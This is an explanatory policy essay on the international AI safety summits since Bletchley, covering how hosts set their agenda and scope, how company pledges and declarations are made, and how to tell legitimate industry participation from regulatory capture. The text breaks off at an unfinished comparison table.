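# Intergovernmental AI Safety Summits: How Industry, Rivalry and Narrow Scope Can Shape Them, and How to Guard Against It

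## How AI summits work and what can go wrong with them

National governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. The first was at Bletchley Park in England, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Geneva is to host the fifth in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, as do academics, civil society groups such as rights organisations and unions, and executives of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The summits have no underlying treaty or fixed membership, and they cannot make law.

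The Bletchley summit dealt mainly with frontier AI and catastrophic risks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale, including human extinction and loss of control over AI systems. Later hosts widened that agenda or turned it towards access and economic growth.

| Summit | Host and date | Size | Main products |
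|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 | About 150 participants; 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration | Bletchley Declaration; plan for testing new models before release; commission for a scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea with the United Kingdom, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 companies; interim scientific report |
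| AI Action Summit, Paris | France, February 2025 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the statement | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; first full scientific report, published shortly before |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India, February 2026 | About 600,000 visitors; 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency endorsed the declaration | New Delhi declaration; Frontier AI Impact Commitments by 13 companies |
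| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland, planned for 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet known | Theme so far: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

### How a summit comes together

A summit begins with a government that wants to host it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the process of choosing a host as ad hoc. The host names the event, sets its themes and decides whom to invite. Much of the detailed preparation falls to sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government.

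Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, led much of the preparation for Bletchley. Clifford told the technology news site DIGIT that he expected about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, chief executives of frontier developers, academics and civil society, which meant "very tough choices about invitations". About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government had settled what they would discuss before they arrived, publishing five objectives eight weeks before the summit and a discussion paper on frontier risks one week before.

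The declaration, the non-binding text that governments endorse at a summit, also takes shape beforehand. Officials circulate a draft, other governments comment, and the host revises it. On 10 February 2026, just over a week before leaders met in New Delhi, EU governments received a text marked "revised", the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It had a gap for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of their names. Apart from those placeholders and some spelling and grammar, it matches the final declaration almost word for word, so a delegate hoping to add a sentence on safety testing at the summit itself would have been too late.

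Endorsing the finished text takes only a government's consent to appear on the list. Parliaments ratify nothing. A government can join long afterwards, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text in October 2024, or stay off the list. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to endorse the Paris statement. The British government's stated reasons, as quoted by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, were that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. (The uncertainty over Paris in the table comes from the same essays, which have 57 countries in one place and 58 in another.)

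Late joiners also explain why reports on New Delhi give anything from 86 to 91 endorsers. As the summit closed, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of 86 countries and two international organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave both the 86 and the total of 88. Three days later the news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, bringing the total to 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts count the EU and the fund twice by adding them to the 92.

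### What the summits produce

Besides the declaration, a summit can yield company commitments and a scientific report. None of these binds anyone in law.

The declarations use soft verbs. At Bletchley, governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". In the New Delhi text, the word "voluntary" appears ten times, at least once in every section after the preamble, and governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the initiatives it mentions. A government that ignores such a text breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself at the next summit.

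Company commitments are voluntary pledges that AI companies sign at a summit, separately from the governments' declaration. The best known are from Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. More companies signed later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. In New Delhi, 13 companies pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The signatories did not accept a regulator or a penalty in either case.

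Bletchley also produced a hybrid document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This chair's statement on testing new models lists ten countries and the EU alongside ten AI developers. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, is not among the countries listed. Documents like this are easy to misclassify, which matters to anyone checking later who promised what.

The scientific report contains no commitments, so its influence depends on whether governments use it. The UK commissioned it at Bletchley from a group of academics led by Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Representatives from the participating countries formed an advisory panel. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government copy, 2024), leaders stated their intention to let such assessments "guide and align our respective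 policies, where appropriate".

### Industry drafting, rivalry framing and one-sided scope

Industry drafting means that companies write rules that will apply to them, or supply the substance of those rules. Rivalry framing means presenting AI policy mainly as a contest between states, so that restraint looks like losing. A summit's scope is the range of harms and benefits it sets out to address. The scope is one-sided when the host attends to only one class of harm, such as catastrophic risks or present-day harms. Present-day harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and fraud.

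Of these problems, only industry drafting can count as capture in the sense political economists use, and even that does not always qualify. Capture occurs when a public process comes to serve the interests of those it should govern, at the public's expense. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and usually obtain rules that benefit them, for instance by keeping competitors out of the market. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss gave a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). It requires that the industry, through its own intent and action, consistently turn regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

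Letting industry draft rules can lead to regulatory capture. A company has a reason to want weak or convenient rules, and drafting gives it the means to get them, but it is capture only if the public also loses. An engineer who explains to officials why a proposed safety test would miss the danger, and so gives them a better test, has supplied the substance of a rule without capturing the regulator. Outsiders need evidence to tell the two cases apart, and doing so is hard.

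Rivalry framing usually fails the intent test for capture. Suppose a minister sincerely believes that a rival state will pull ahead if domestic companies have to slow down for safety checks, and so argues at the summit for a weaker text. Ministers on the other side hear this and reason the same way about their own companies. Developers in both countries end up with lighter obligations without having to lobby for them. If a company spreads the rivalry message itself, however, the framing becomes a tool of capture.

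A summit's scope also affects which companies face awkward questions. Sellers of today's hiring software and face-recognition systems avoid some of them if a summit covers only future catastrophes, and frontier developers avoid being asked how they would notice a dangerous capability if it covers only present-day harms, or only benefits. But the host may have its own reasons for choosing the subject. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain convene a global summit on the *ethical* use of AI, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The summit Britain held five years later was about frontier safety. By then ChatGPT had appeared and sharpened official worry about advanced systems. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety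 Summit attendees* (2023). India came away from the New Delhi summit with announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment. Both governments had something to gain from their choice of theme, whatever companies thought of it.

These distinctions affect which remedies will work. A conflict-of-interest rule, which requires people with a stake in an outcome to disclose it, step back or stay out, could keep a company's adviser from drafting that company's pledge. It would not address a minister who sincerely believes their country is in an AI race, or a host who has already set the agenda.

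### Why a text without legal force can matter

Summit declarations are not binding, but some of their wording has carried over into later texts. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Seoul texts adopted the term "frontier AI" and gave particular responsibilities to the organisations that develop it. Such a definition determines which companies a later rule covers, and delegates who start from an agreed term seldom have reason to reopen it. Omissions can matter too, such as the absence of the word "safety" from the New Delhi declaration.

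Summits have also created institutions, or at least given governments an occasion to create them. At Bletchley, the UK announced its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The United States, Singapore and others set up their own. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU wrote of a "shared ambition to develop an international network" among such bodies. By early 2025, according to Velasco and colleagues, that network had members from nine countries and the EU. The British and American institutes have since changed their names and shifted towards national security, but they still test models.

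Summit commitments can also influence later regulation. The UK government's summary of Bletchley records that some participants already thought voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". According to a memo by Velasco and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. Companies can use that code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. So if a company helps to weaken the wording of a voluntary pledge, the weaker wording could reappear in a document that regulators rely on. The memo is not a disinterested source, since two of its thirty authors work at Google DeepMind and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. Some of what the summits passed on also began with companies. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, catalogues the safety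 frameworks that companies have published. Anthropic and OpenAI had both issued theirs in 2023, before the Seoul pledge spread the practice.

### The case that the summits are too weak to capture

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the worry is misplaced. Influencing a summit takes effort, and a company with spare lobbyists would do better to send them to Brussels or Washington, where a single clause in a law can cost it a lot of money.

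Much of the record supports this view. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give the UK institute the access they had promised, a finding repeated in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The UK hosted the first summit and then refrained from regulating frontier development, as Ritchie and colleagues note. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) found the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and some policymakers thought it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI altogether in a speech there. The United States still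 endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it saw little in the text to constrain it.

A weak pledge can still be useful to a company if it takes the place of a binding rule. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The reply shows how a government can use a voluntary pledge to deflect a question about a compulsory one, though one press-office answer does not show that the pledges displaced a law, and perhaps no law was coming. Such a pledge is also easy to influence, since few outsiders bother to contest a text that binds nobody.

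The sceptic's case is therefore strongest for declarations like New Delhi's, which contain almost nothing of substance to distort. It is weaker for the testing institutes and for pledges that officials later reuse in binding rules.

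## Telling industry influence from industry participation

Organisers have two good reasons to invite AI companies to a summit. Developers know things about their systems that no ministry knows, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release. They also control the models that governments want to govern. At Bletchley, ministers could agree that outsiders should test new models, but only the developers could give testers access. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, largely because of what companies know.

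Companies don't always bring what justified inviting them, though. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI and counted the sources each commenter cited. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Counting citations misses what a company knows from its own servers, which is the knowledge a summit needs, but a company that offers neither sources nor its own data has not supplied that knowledge. Inviting companies because they control the models can disappoint too, as the delays in opening models to testers after Bletchley showed.

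Industry's help also tends to come mixed with self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired several former senior officials. Those former officials gave Congress useful information about cybercrime, along with points that suited the company. They were both experts and lobbyists, so sorting participants into those two groups would not have helped. It is more useful to look at whether and how the text changed.

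### A test for capture

Someone judging a provision in a declaration or pledge can ask what it would have said without the companies, who gains from the difference, and whether anyone can trace the change to the companies.

The test follows Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Neither a bad text that companies did not influence nor a good text that they wrote counts as capture. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, this one does not require proof of intent, which outsiders at a summit can rarely get.

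Whether a company has captured a law depends largely on which law legislators would otherwise have passed. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, a 2021 article, treats a Microsoft blog post from December 2018 as an apparent case of capture. The post set out what a law on facial recognition should contain, including independent testing, human review of important decisions and guarantees against discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a halt to the technology until developers met strict conditions, and in Washington State Microsoft was trying to rule out a ban. Microsoft's list looks generous to the public compared with no law at all, but unlike a ban, it lets the company go on selling the technology.

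The best baseline for judging industry influence on a summit document is an earlier draft of the same document. The previous summit's text is a worse baseline because the host and the politics have changed. Civil society's requests are a worse baseline still, because governments may never have been willing to grant them.

The inquiry has to continue past the second question even when companies turn out to have gained. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) gives a formal reason for caution. It models one firm that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, each deciding how much to invest in safety and performance. If a regulator sets the minimum for safety investment badly, total safety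 can fall, because the first firm cuts its own effort and relies on the duties of the second. A better-designed rule can raise safety and leave both firms better off. A developer can therefore profit from a good rule, or from a harmful one it never asked for. The model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

"The public interest" also needs to be defined. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore name the goal that has suffered, because someone who cares more about innovation than about transparency may honestly reach a different verdict on the same clause.

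Tracing the change is usually the hardest part, even where the law requires a written record. American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. Researchers who study these records still disagree, as Tran and colleagues recount. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later work by Susan Yackee and others found that it did. Large computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain. One analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so even a company that an agency cites by name may not have changed the rule.

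Summits do not have to record who proposed each change to a draft, so an investigator depends on drafts that somebody happens to publish, registers of meetings and freedom of information requests. A host who expects to face accusations later could keep dated drafts and note where each change came from, which would take very little effort.

The test can be applied to the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Google's 2021 submission, which asked legislators to clarify that the draft law did not cover open-source software. The final Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency duties. Influence is plausible because the result matches an earlier request, but others may have asked for the same thing, and legislators may have wanted it anyway. The exemption benefits Google, but also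 university laboratories and hobbyists who publish their models, so this evidence does not prove capture. Capture would look more likely if a company claimed the exemption for a model that was "open" only in its advertising, because the public would lose the Act's protection without getting an open model in return. Yew and Judge raise this worry about Meta's Llama models, whose open-source status is disputed.

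### What policy insiders report

Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because most influence of this kind leaves no public record. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

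The study covers American policy and warns that capture in international institutions may look very different. The right-hand column below therefore extrapolates from the study's categories to summits.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | What it could look like at a summit |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | The host builds the programme around a company's own list of dangers |
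| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 | Executives meet sherpas while the declaration is still a draft |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 | Authors of the scientific report depend on a developer for grants |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | A company presents its best applications and keeps quiet about failed tests |
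| Status: deference to expertise or fame | 7 | Ministers listen to a famous founder over a specialist they have never heard of |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles or co-host press events in summit week |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An official receives a prestigious speaking invitation |
| Revolving door between government and industry | 3 to 6 | A former sherpa comes back in a company's delegation |
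| Relationship networks | 3 to 6 | An executive phones a friend in the host's office |
| Group identity | 3 to 6 | A lobbyist asks a minister to stand up for the country's own AI company |
| Capture of private regulators, such as auditors | 3 to 6 | The firm that vouches for a pledge earns fees from the company that signed it |
| Public relations | 3 to 6 | An advertising campaign runs in the host country beforehand |
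| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Objections to a draft arrive too late for anyone to discuss them |
| Information overload | 1 | A small delegation receives hundreds of technical pages the night before |

The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The difference between 15 and 1 is probably meaningful, but with such a small sample, chosen partly by convenience, the difference between 10 and 9 is not.

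Agenda-setting would matter at least as much at a summit as in Washington, because the host fixes the themes before most guests are involved. The interviewees said that companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation will make the country lose its lead over China, and by publishing their own safety practices, which then become the obvious template for a rule. They said companies also prefer to argue about technical details, which the same former staffer compared to debating the military about statistics that the military produces and knows better. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

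The advocacy figures they cite show unequal access. In 2023, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held. These figures don't answer any of the three questions in the test above.

The interviewees most feared weak regulation, or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses that use a model but not on its developer, and rules that amount to self-regulation. Some worried that rules would favour one public goal and neglect others. A smaller number expected lax enforcement, and one recalled how long Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. None thought companies were trying to reshape the regulatory institutions themselves. In early 2024, when there was still little regulation to capture,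 most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence it had.

Wei and colleagues call their remedies preliminary. They recommend technical expertise inside government and civil society, non-industry funding for researchers and auditors, and more disclosure of meetings and gifts. They also want tougher ethics rules for officials who move to companies, and safeguards such as watchdogs, independent reviews and public advocates. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought targeted measures against deference and friendship were close to hopeless. But a ban on moving between government and industry also keeps out people who understand the technology, and wide consultation takes time.

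Of these remedies, involving unions and rights groups early suits summits particularly well. A European interviewee said the stage before anyone drafts a proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the proposal will look like. Once a text is as settled as New Delhi's was before leaders met, these groups can comment on it but have little chance of changing it.

### Counting capture in news reports

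Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reach a much darker view than most of those interviewees. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From those meetings and from earlier research, including work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, they drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

- Direct influence on policy has four mechanisms, among them lobbying and political contributions.
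- Conflicting involvement has three, including the revolving door and officials who own shares in companies they oversee.
- Market influence has four, such as setting standards through a consortium that leaves others out.
- Elusion of law has six, from ignoring a law to retaliating against whistleblowers.
- Epistemic and discourse influence has ten, including hype, "ethics washing" and governments that adopt industry's framing.

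Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and labelled the mechanisms they found, with a final tally of 249 instances. Epistemic and discourse influence was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law. Forty-nine articles also contained at least one narrative that the researchers judged to be a justification for capture. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles. Complaints about red tape followed at 15%, and appeals to the national interest came third, at between 12% and 15%. Competitiveness appeared in 12% and inconsistent rules in 7%.

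The 100 articles are really two collections. The researchers drew 25 at random from a pool that they had shared among themselves because the stories concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 are Reuters reports from a systematic search covering three periods: the months around the Bletchley summit and the EU's negotiations on the AI Act, then those around Seoul and those around Paris. (Birhane and colleagues' web summary dates all 100 articles to those events, but the paper describes that search only for the 75.)

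The difference between the collections is large enough to change the findings:

| Share of articles containing | The 25 chosen articles | The 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |
| Any justifying narrative | 52% | 48% |

Lobbying appears in ten of the 25 articles (40%) and about two of the 75 (3%). The pooled figure of 12% describes neither set. The 40% reflects how the researchers collected the articles, and the 3% is a poor guide to how much lobbying goes on, because wire reports about summits seldom mention private meetings. Insiders are better placed to see lobbying, and 13 of the 17 interviews in the earlier study raised advocacy as important. The last row is more reliable. About half the articles in each set contained some argument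 of this kind, so its frequency does not depend on the researchers' choice of stories.

Even the Reuters set leans towards companies. To narrow thousands of search results, the researchers kept only articles with certain words in their titles. Nine of the 17 search terms were the names of companies or Elon Musk. "Summit" was another, but an article from the Seoul period could be included without mentioning Seoul. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around Paris. That could mean companies were pressing harder by early 2025, or that Reuters was covering different topics.

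Labelling was also difficult. Before discussing their choices, the two readers matched exactly on 21 articles, overlapped on another 44, and had no mechanism in common on the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve when a reader can pick several labels out of 27, but the two had often disagreed about what a story showed despite using the same codebook. For example, one read a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. The pair discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. Discussion catches mistakes, but another pair might have settled on different labels.

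The labels also do not establish that capture occurred. The scheme can record a mechanism of capture when a minister repeats an industry argument, even if the minister already believed it and no rule changed. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, received the label "no capture". Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether these mechanisms affected any regulation. They nonetheless urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That call has to rest on the wider literature they review, because the counts cannot support it. The counts do show that arguments against regulation are common in news about AI policy, and the 27 mechanisms make a useful checklist for anyone looking for capture.

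### Does "AI safety" serve the incumbents?

Since Bletchley, critics have suspected that safety itself is the means of capture. They have two different stories in mind.

The older argument, from Stigler, is that strict rules protect large companies because small rivals can't afford the same licences, audits and lawyers. Metcalf's article "AI safety and regulatory capture" (2025), as summarised by the reference site Longterm Wiki, argues that the field has enormous potential for this kind of capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the argument to new technology in general. A badly designed rule concentrates its benefits on a few companies and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so those companies have more reason to get involved in shaping it. Dickinson prefers to leave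 most problems to existing law on fraud, contracts and injury.

Regulation can serve an industry's interests without anyone being dishonest. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old economists' fable. The Baptists campaign to ban Sunday liquor sales because they believe drinking is wrong, and the bootleggers welcome the ban because they sell more on Sundays. The beneficiaries don't have to be AI developers, either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry might try to capture an AI regulator, since AI threatens their business.

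Yew and Judge argue almost the opposite, that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. In their account, a developer publishes a safety framework and presents the tests behind it as rigorous, which makes the voluntary promise look sufficient. When a legislator proposes a binding rule, the developer replies that the science of testing is too young. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, Anthropic called that immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then adds to the prestige of the tests, while the rule is delayed.

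Yew and Judge do not say that the tests fail to protect anyone, or that companies are insincere about them. The science being young may also be a good reason to delay a law. But the argument is suspect when a company calls its tests too immature for a law while relying on them to show that a model is safe enough to release. The Seoul pledges are worth examining for this inconsistency because they rest on such frameworks.

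Defenders of safety rules reply that companies have often fought those rules. *Platformer*'s "The case for a little AI regulation", published while delegates were meeting at Bletchley, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and noted that even challengers to the largest firms were asking governments to step in. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed SB 1047 and sought exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, only three experts discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps small firms out.

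This reply seriously weakens the first story. If safety rules reliably protected large developers, they would not work so hard to weaken those rules. But companies differ, and some may welcome a rule that writes their existing practice into law and makes competitors catch up, as one interviewee suggested. The reply does not weaken Yew and Judge's argument, because they expect companies to resist binding rules.

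Someone who believes both stories can treat either a company's support for a rule or its opposition as evidence of capture, so nothing the company does could clear it. Companies also make accusations of capture themselves, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these, since they serve the accusers' interests. A firm that wants no regulation has good reason to claim that a proposed safety rule favours its larger rivals. The way to avoid these problems is to examine the particular provision and ask what it replaced and who lost by the change.

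### Warning signs

An organiser, a delegate or a journalist could observe each of the signs below. A sign is rated "strong" if it provides much of the evidence needed to answer the three questions of the test, and "weak" if it is also consistent with ordinary participation.

| Sign | Evidence of capture | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public protection disappears between two dated drafts after a company asked for its removal, and nobody gives another reason | Strong | The drafts show what changed, who wanted it and who lost |
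| The final text copies a company's wording, and that wording narrows the company's own duties | Strong | Copying alone could mean the company had simply written the clearest sentence |
| A government drops a rule it had already drafted after companies offer a voluntary pledge in its place | Strong | The abandoned draft shows what the pledge displaced |
| A company backs a protection in public and opposes it in private meetings, and the protection then fails | Strong | The outcome follows the position that the company hid |
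| Companies see the draft well before civil society does | Weak | They had an opportunity, but may not have changed anything |
| Someone drafting the text owns shares in a company it covers | Weak | The drafter has a motive, but the text may be sound |
| A former official attends in a company's delegation | Weak | The company may have wanted the expertise |
| Executives outnumber civil society on the guest list | Weak | The list shows access and says nothing about the text |
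| A company praises the result | Weak | Good rules can suit companies too |
| A minister repeats that regulation stifles innovation | Weak | The minister may have thought so all along |
| A company campaigns for a safety rule, or against one | Weak | Either position can be sincere or self-serving |

Five weak signs of industry influence may together be little more informative than one, because they can all have the same cause. A big summit with a trade fair attached, for example, will show most of these signs just because many companies came.

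Even a weak sign of industry influence can be a good reason to act. Judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own, and nobody has to prove that they would have ruled unfairly. Similarly, a summit host can reassign drafting from an official with a stake in the result, or send the draft to civil society on the day companies receive it, without accusing anyone of capture.

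## Setting the scope: catastrophic risks, present-day harms, or both

A host decides a summit's scope first, and most later choices follow from it. A summit on engineered pathogens needs virologists and security officials, while one on automated hiring needs unions and employment lawyers. Once the invitations have gone out and officials have started drafting, few participants will be there to argue for a subject outside the scope, and the draft will have no paragraph where it fits.

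Hosts have erred in both directions. Britain left most present-day harms to other bodies, while France and India left severe risks almost entirely out of their summit texts.

### Bletchley: two risks and a list of exclusions

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction first published five weeks before the event, defines AI safety broadly as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harm to individuals. The summit was to have a much narrower scope, covering misuse, such as an attacker using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system does not act as its makers intend. It was to consider these risks in frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities.

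The government said it was leaving out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation because they were "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by domestic policy. This is a respectable reason, since a two-day summit has little time and would waste it by repeating the OECD's work.

But this reason holds only if the other body is dealing with the harm. The British domestic policy was a white paper that "makes no regulatory changes", as Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The argument has been stronger abroad. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature, which is more than any summit has produced, although it gives governments a lot of freedom in how they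 apply it to companies. Anyone judging a host's exclusions can ask which body has taken on each excluded subject and what that body can do about it.

The term "frontier AI" also drew suspicion. Infosecurity Magazine traced it to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023, and noted that four developers adopted it when they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, attributes the paper to researchers from several developers and policy organisations, not to OpenAI alone. Either way, people at the companies helped to popularise the term that set the summit's scope. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation.

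Strait's objection is much stronger against the industry's definition than against the government's. The Forum's version covered models that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. No product already on sale can do that, so a company could accept duties for frontier models without having any for its current products. Britain's "match or exceed" also covers the leading products of the day, which made it less convenient for companies on this point. Strait was right that the target moves, though. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind the best ones now, and it drops out of the definition even if people still use it. Neither version covers the simpler software that a local council might use to flag benefit fraud.

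On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla among the signatories. They objected to the guest list and called the event "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender based on their postcode. Dealing with today's harms, they wrote, would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

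Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. A government facing that criticism has its own reason to prefer discussing future AI, whether or not companies encourage it.

US Vice President Harris gave the most quoted reply to the British agenda in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's opening day. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She also described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a father imprisoned because facial recognition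 misidentified him. She concluded that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris used "existential" to mean both the end of humanity and the ruin of one person's life. Her examples show why it would be wrong to rank harms only by the number of people affected, since the man without healthcare is no better off because his neighbours still have theirs. But a host can't use them to work out how to divide a two-day summit between the two kinds of harm.

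Bletchley's discussions were also wider than its official scope. The UK government's discussion paper pointed to social harms alongside misuse and loss of control, and its account of the meeting records "substantive discussion" of AI's wider effects on society. In the declaration, governments named human rights, fairness, bias and privacy and called all of these issues "critically important". But the declaration gave present-day harms only one paragraph, and the work programme at the end is limited to an "agenda for addressing frontier AI risk". The summit's main products, including the testing plan and the scientific report, all dealt with advanced models.

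### Paris and New Delhi: severe risks leave the text

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five themes. In an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, French special envoy Anne Bouverot explained that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". But the summit's official press kit described safety and security as "central to trust", and trust as a condition for AI that serves the public interest.

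India's reasons had more to do with who benefits from AI. As Singh and colleagues explain, the Indian government wanted to shift the focus from building frontier models safely to using AI to help people in farming, health and education whom existing technology serves badly. It also wanted developing countries to have a say in rules that leading AI developers had done much to shape. This is a serious argument, because a country whose languages the best models handle poorly is already at a disadvantage, and an agenda about the dangers of those models does little to help it.

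Neither host had to delete severe risks in order to add other subjects, but the texts show that this is roughly what happened.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
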